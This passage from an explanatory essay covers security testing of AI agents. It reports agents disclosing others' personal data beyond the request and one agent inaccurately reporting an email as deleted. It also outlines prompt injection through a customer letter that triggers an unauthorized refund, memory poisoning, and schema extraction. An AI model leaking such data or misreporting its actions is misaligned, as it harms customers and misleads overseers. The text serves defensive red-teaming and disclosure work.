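These figures do not apply to a program that only asks questions. *Agent Interrogator*'s documentation describes no commands that its model can run, so a hostile answer would more likely corrupt the profile than take over the computer.

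#### Containing a compromised tester

Pasquini and colleagues propose a design that assumes the attacker will eventually control the worker. The worker holds no secrets and shares no folders with the orchestrator, which treats everything the worker returns as hostile. All traffic passes through a separate gateway that blocks addresses outside the test scope, and only the user can change its rules. Tools that need special privileges run in their own containers, where the model can use only a few fixed functions.

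The design follows sensibly from the failures the researchers found, but they did not test a working version. Some problems also remain unsolved. If the network rules are too loose, an attacker who controls the worker can still use it against others. An attacker can also plant text in an agent's long-term memory and wait for a later session, and having a person approve every memory entry would be impractical. The researchers suggest sharing as little memory as possible between tests.

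Blocking addresses also slows discovery, because the tester has to approve each newly found agent before contacting it. This delay matters little for a bank that needs consent to contact other companies' agents.

A profiling program can add an isolated parser, a model without tools or memory that reads one reply and returns only fixed fields. If a reply manipulates the parser, the damage should be limited to a wrong entry. But fixed fields lose useful hints. For example, the mail tool's description mentioned a case archive that appeared in none of its arguments, and a parser with fields only for names and arguments would have omitted this detail. The tester should keep the original text for a person to read and not feed it back to the main model.

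### The profile as a map for an attacker

The documentation for *Agent Interrogator* suggests using a profile to generate test inputs for each function and to tailor injection attempts to its parameters. A thief could use a stolen profile in the same way. A map of the whole chain is even more valuable because it may combine knowledge that the bank, the processor and the fraud firm never had in one place.

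The records used to build a profile can be more sensitive than the profile itself. In verbose mode, *Agent Interrogator* logs every prompt and response. Pasquini and colleagues list stored logs and earlier findings among what an attacker could steal from testing agents. In one program, an attacker who controlled the worker could read all users' conversation histories, including any passwords they had typed.

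A tester can also collect personal data without asking for it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the full message. In another exchange, a researcher asked for a list of recent messages to help find some lost ones. The agent returned details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine.

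Asking an agent to check its answer can lead it to disclose more data. One agent first listed six emails, then 18 when a researcher asked it to verify the list. A tester who repeats questions to find missing tools should ask only about tools and stop if customer data appears.

#### Redaction, storage and retention

Redaction works best before a reply reaches the tester's model or log. If the tester removes a card number only from the finished profile, the number remains in the conversation record. The shared version can describe what happened without the sensitive value:

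| What the tester found | What the shared profile says | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| A working access key | A reply exposed a key to the case archive | The means to confirm which key it was |
| Another customer's details | B returned one record outside the caller's permission | The means to identify the customer |
| Names of other banks that use B | B serves other banks | Knowledge of who else may be affected |
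| The text of a successful attack | A letter caused an unauthorized label | The means to repeat the test |

The owner of the affected system may need the missing details to replace the key, warn the customer or check a fix, and the tester can give the owner those details separately. Invented names and reference numbers can stay, because they help each company find the test in its logs.

The tester should encrypt the full records, keep them away from the computer that talks to the agents, and store each client's records separately. Separate storage prevents a break-in during one test from exposing another client's flaws.

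Keeping the records lets the tester compare tool lists later and show that a test stayed in scope, but deleting them protects everyone if the tester's systems are attacked. A reasonable compromise is to delete raw conversations once the owners have verified the repairs, and keep a redacted profile until the next test. The tester can also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of a deleted tool list, which would show whether the list had changed but not how.

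Test data also remains inside the agents. The email that an agent reported deleting was still on the server, so a tester cannot rely on A's report that it has deleted an invented case. The owners have to check A's memory, the mailbox and the case database themselves.

### Disclosing a flaw that has several owners

The refund flaw lies between the bank and the payment processor. If the tester tells only the bank, the processor may keep accepting similar requests from other banks. If the tester sends both companies the full evidence, each learns details of the other's system that it does not need.

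The tester can instead write one shared description of the broken rule and a private appendix for each company. In the shared part, the tester would explain that text from a customer's letter can cause a refund. The bank's appendix would show how A passed on the text, and the processor's would show how B acted on it. The fraud firm would need a report only if C contributed to the flaw or could help stop it.

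The companies should agree on the following before the test starts:

- who coordinates the repair and talks to the tester
- which company may see which evidence
- who can stop the dangerous connection at once
- when the tester may publish, and what happens if one company does not respond

If the bank can turn off automatic forwarding within an hour but the processor needs weeks to change B, the bank should act first. Its change would protect only its own customers, so the processor would still have to warn other banks that use B. Publishing as soon as the first company finished its repair would leave those banks exposed, while waiting indefinitely would let a slow company keep everyone else uninformed. A fixed publication date with a limited extension is a fair way to balance these risks.

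*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* gives detailed attack paths for named programs and does not say whether their maintainers had advance notice. These details help users judge the risk, but they also help attackers if the maintainers have not yet fixed the flaws.

### How much cards and listings should reveal

Unit 42 advises operators to instruct agents to block attempts to extract their instructions or tool schemas. The bank has some reason to do this, because customers do not need the mail tool's exact name and arguments, but an attacker could use them to write a more convincing injection. Hiding them might slow an attack and cause more failed attempts, which the bank could notice.

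Concealment is weak protection, however. Zheng and colleagues found that instructions to keep a system prompt secret only partly reduced what they could recover. The agent that withheld the social security number when asked directly still disclosed it as part of the full email. An attacker also needs only one useful answer, not the reasonably complete list that a defender needs.

Hiding what an agent does also affects legitimate callers. A host agent that cannot see what another agent does may send it the wrong task or fail to ask the customer for consent before sharing data. An MCP server can hardly hide a tool's name and arguments, because the model needs them to call the tool.

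Some proposals would add MCP labels showing whether a tool reads private data, handles untrusted text or can send data out. A client could then require approval before an agent combined all three, but the same labels would show an attacker which tools to combine. Model Context Protocol reports that some companies want many more labels, while developers of autonomous agents often prefer to rely on sandboxes.

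The case for disclosing these properties seems stronger. An attacker can often guess from a tool's name that it sends mail, but a client needs a clear label to apply a rule automatically. The label still has to come from a server the client trusts, and the bank should keep its other controls.

Operators can give different readers different amounts of detail. The public version of B's card could show that B handles payment disputes, may change records and shares data with a fraud-checking company. A logged-in partner could also see which actions require approval. A tester with the processor's consent could receive the full tool list and C's address. None of these versions should include access keys.

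This arrangement would let the bank discover that another company is involved without sending B any questions, but competitors could also learn that the processor uses a subcontractor. If the processor finds that unacceptable, it can disclose the subcontractor only to partners. An outside tester would then have to record that part of the chain as unknown.
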